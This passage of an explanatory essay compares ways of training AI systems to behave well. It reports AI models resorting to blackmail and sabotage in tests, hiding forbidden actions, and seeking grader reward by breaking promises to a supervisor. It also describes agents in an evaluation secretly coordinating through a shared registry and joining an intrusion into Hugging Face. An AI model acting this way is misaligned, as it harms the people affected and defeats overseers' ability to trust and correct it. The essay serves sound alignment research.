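The 15% is surprising because all of the roughly 10,000 examples in that dataset showed an AI resisting almost the same temptation as in the tests. To improve the examples, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions that encouraged it to think about its values, then deleted those instructions before using its answers for training. Examples that included good reasons for the behaviour worked much better than examples of good behaviour alone. The datasets differed in size, but the results were similar when the researchers repeated part of the comparison with 8,000 examples in each.

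The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size, even though in its examples the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This depended on the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training.

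Kutasov and colleagues then ran an automated audit that covers many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Melting Pot found a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. A developer who trains on a test can also no longer use it to detect the problem.

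In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also cut the rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was not a hard test. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

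Training a model on documents that describe its intended values can determine what it learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) trained models on documents that described different values, then gave them identical further training. The models could still end up with different values. As with cooperation in a simulated society, examples of good conduct are usually compatible with several motives, but a developer can state the intended motive in a document.

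Training of this kind takes little computation. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 3 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the estimate for a million 100-round games between two such models. Most of the work is in writing the constitution, generating many versions of the data and testing each result.

A replication suggests that how well direct training works depends on the starting model. OpenAI had reported broad improvements from reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model with 100 training steps, or about 51,000 sampled answers. Other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, and that the newer ones had less room to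 improve.

### Where the training doesn't reach

A model can learn to behave well in one role without changing much in others. Before the additional training, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back in those scenarios on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. If so, the earlier training had shaped how the model behaved as Claude more than how it behaved in general.

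Training models directly to behave well is still unreliable. Lindsey (2026), who leads a team at Anthropic that studies the inner workings of models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's examples of recent misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems include exploits against real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

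Developers also can't be sure of removing an unwanted behaviour by reading the training data and taking out the examples that seem to teach it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied data in which one model's answers serve as training examples for another. They traced the trained model's blackmail in a contrived test largely to the model that had written the answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not.

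External reviewers do not yet give alignment training much credit for the safety of current models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, responded in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agree that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and they call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the good record of directly trained models is weak evidence of how more capable ones will behave.

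### Learning to please the grader

Direct training needs a way to score behaviour, and a model may learn to pursue the score instead of the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). It is hard to detect because an honest model and a reward-seeker both tell the truth when the grader rewards honesty.

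To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to be impossible without it. The table shows how often versions of OpenAI's o3 from two stages of training broke the promise.

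| Stage of reinforcement learning | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model late in training would have looked very trustworthy if it believed its grader valued honesty. The same pattern appeared with harmless coding preferences, where the grader's influence grew over training while the relative influence of other authorities changed little.

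These versions of o3 had been through reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how OpenAI's released models behave. The effect also may not occur in all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a replication with the open model Olmo 3 that did not find it.

Still, Højmark and colleagues give a reason to worry about the usual remedy, which is to train in more situations. A competent reward-seeking model works out what the grader rewards in each new situation and scores as well as a model with the intended motives, so training does not favour either.

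More varied training might make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical account of how traits spread during reinforcement learning, predicts that greater variety with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. If a developer divides training equally among 100 environments, a trick that works in only one is reinforced in 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of it. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

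This prediction is also a problem for environment design. Designers want rich worlds and varied partners so that agents learn something general, but the most general lesson may be to find out what earns reward. The prediction also seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that more varied safety training improved behaviour in unfamiliar tests. Both the prediction and the finding could be true, since the tests didn't measure whether the model behaved well for the intended reason.

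### Traits that spread along with reward

Training can also strengthen traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average of a trait. In a simple simulation, only the quality of an answer earned reward, but a second trait became more common when it tended to occur in better answers and rarer when it tended to occur in worse ones. If no answer displayed the trait, it could not spread.

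In the simplest model of such selection, the speed at which a trait spreads is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it),

where p is the share of answers that display the trait. With the same advantage in reward, a trait found in half of the answers spreads about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them. A model's habits before reinforcement learning therefore matter a great deal.

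Developers have also used a similar equation to make useful predictions about a real language model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that behaviours relevant to alignment were already visible before reinforcement learning, though some became much more or less common during it. After fitting one constant to a single run, the developers could predict fairly well how much different parts of the reward would improve across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. This makes the results of direct training somewhat more predictable, provided that the developer thinks to measure the right traits in advance.

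### Who benefits

Direct training can teach models to help people from the start. Kutasov and colleagues' advice examples are about helping users, and their tests measure harm to humans. Agents that learn by interacting with each other get no such training unless a designer includes people in their environment.

Models trained to help people may still cooperate with one another at people's expense. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks in separate computing environments. The agents discovered that they could all reach the same software registry and used it as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents helped others without gaining anything, while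 some refused to take part or held back.

Nobody has established how the agents came to behave this way, but the episode shows that successful cooperation among agents can be harmful. A developer who measured only how well the agents worked together would have scored the episode as a success.

### Comparing the two routes

| Test | Environment design | Direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Depends on seeds, exploration and partners, but some set-ups succeed nearly every time | Some datasets work very well and similar ones barely help; results vary between models |
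| Changed conditions | Cooperation often fails with strangers or new incentives | Teaching reasons can carry over to very different tests, but many changes stay narrow |
| Side effects | Exploitation of weak partners, hostility to outsiders, better deception | Reward-seeking, and traits that spread along with reward |
| Beneficiary | Mainly other agents, unless people affect the reward | People, if the data and rewards are about them |
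| Cost | Affordable for short games, out of reach for a replay of evolution | Little computation, but a lot of work on data and testing |

Direct training has a clear advantage in cost and in who benefits. It also seems to hold up better when conditions change, but this is less certain because the evidence for the two methods is so different. Most experiments on environment design used small networks in simple games, while the best results for direct training come from large language models that had already learned a great deal about human morality. Both methods risk producing reward-seeking, since environments also reward agents for what they do.

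### Combining them

A developer could combine both routes, first using direct training to give a model good intentions towards people, then using practice with other agents to teach it skills that are hard to convey in examples, such as when to stop trusting a partner. This order makes sense if traits spread in proportion to how common they already are, because a model that rarely exploits anyone would have little exploitation for selection to amplify.

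The practice could also undo the earlier training, as ordinary reinforcement learning eroded the cooperative tendencies of Piche and colleagues' language models. Brennan and colleagues analyse a related danger in a model where an agent counts how often its environment has rewarded finishing a task and how often it has rewarded good conduct.

Suppose each count starts at 1, and the agent breaks a rule with a probability equal to the task's share of the total. After 998 lessons that reward good conduct, it breaks the rule in one case out of 1,000. If it then trains in an environment that rewards only finishing the task, it breaks the rule in one case out of ten after 110 lessons and in half of cases after 998. An agent that remembers only its last 100 lessons would reach those levels after about 10 and 50 lessons, however long its earlier training lasted. Serious violations can therefore become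 common well before the agent's overall disposition seems to have changed.

Mixing lessons about conduct into the practice would slow this down, but occasional rewards for cheating would still do harm. In the main version of the model, the environment rewards either the task or good conduct in each generation, and only the copies of the agent that chose the rewarded action reproduce. If it rewards the task 80% of the time, the population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of the copies choose the task. An individual copy would succeed more often by always choosing the task, but a population of such copies would die out the first time the environment rewarded conduct. By the same logic, a practice environment that rewards exploiting a partner in one generation out of twenty favours a population in which one copy in twenty does so.

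For actions that must never happen, Brennan and colleagues consider a fixed prohibition that no later experience can change. This avoids gradual erosion, but it could do serious harm if the rule is mistaken. Rules about when to share, forgive or retaliate depend too much on the situation to be fixed, so a developer would have to keep testing them throughout training, with partners and payoffs that the training did not include.
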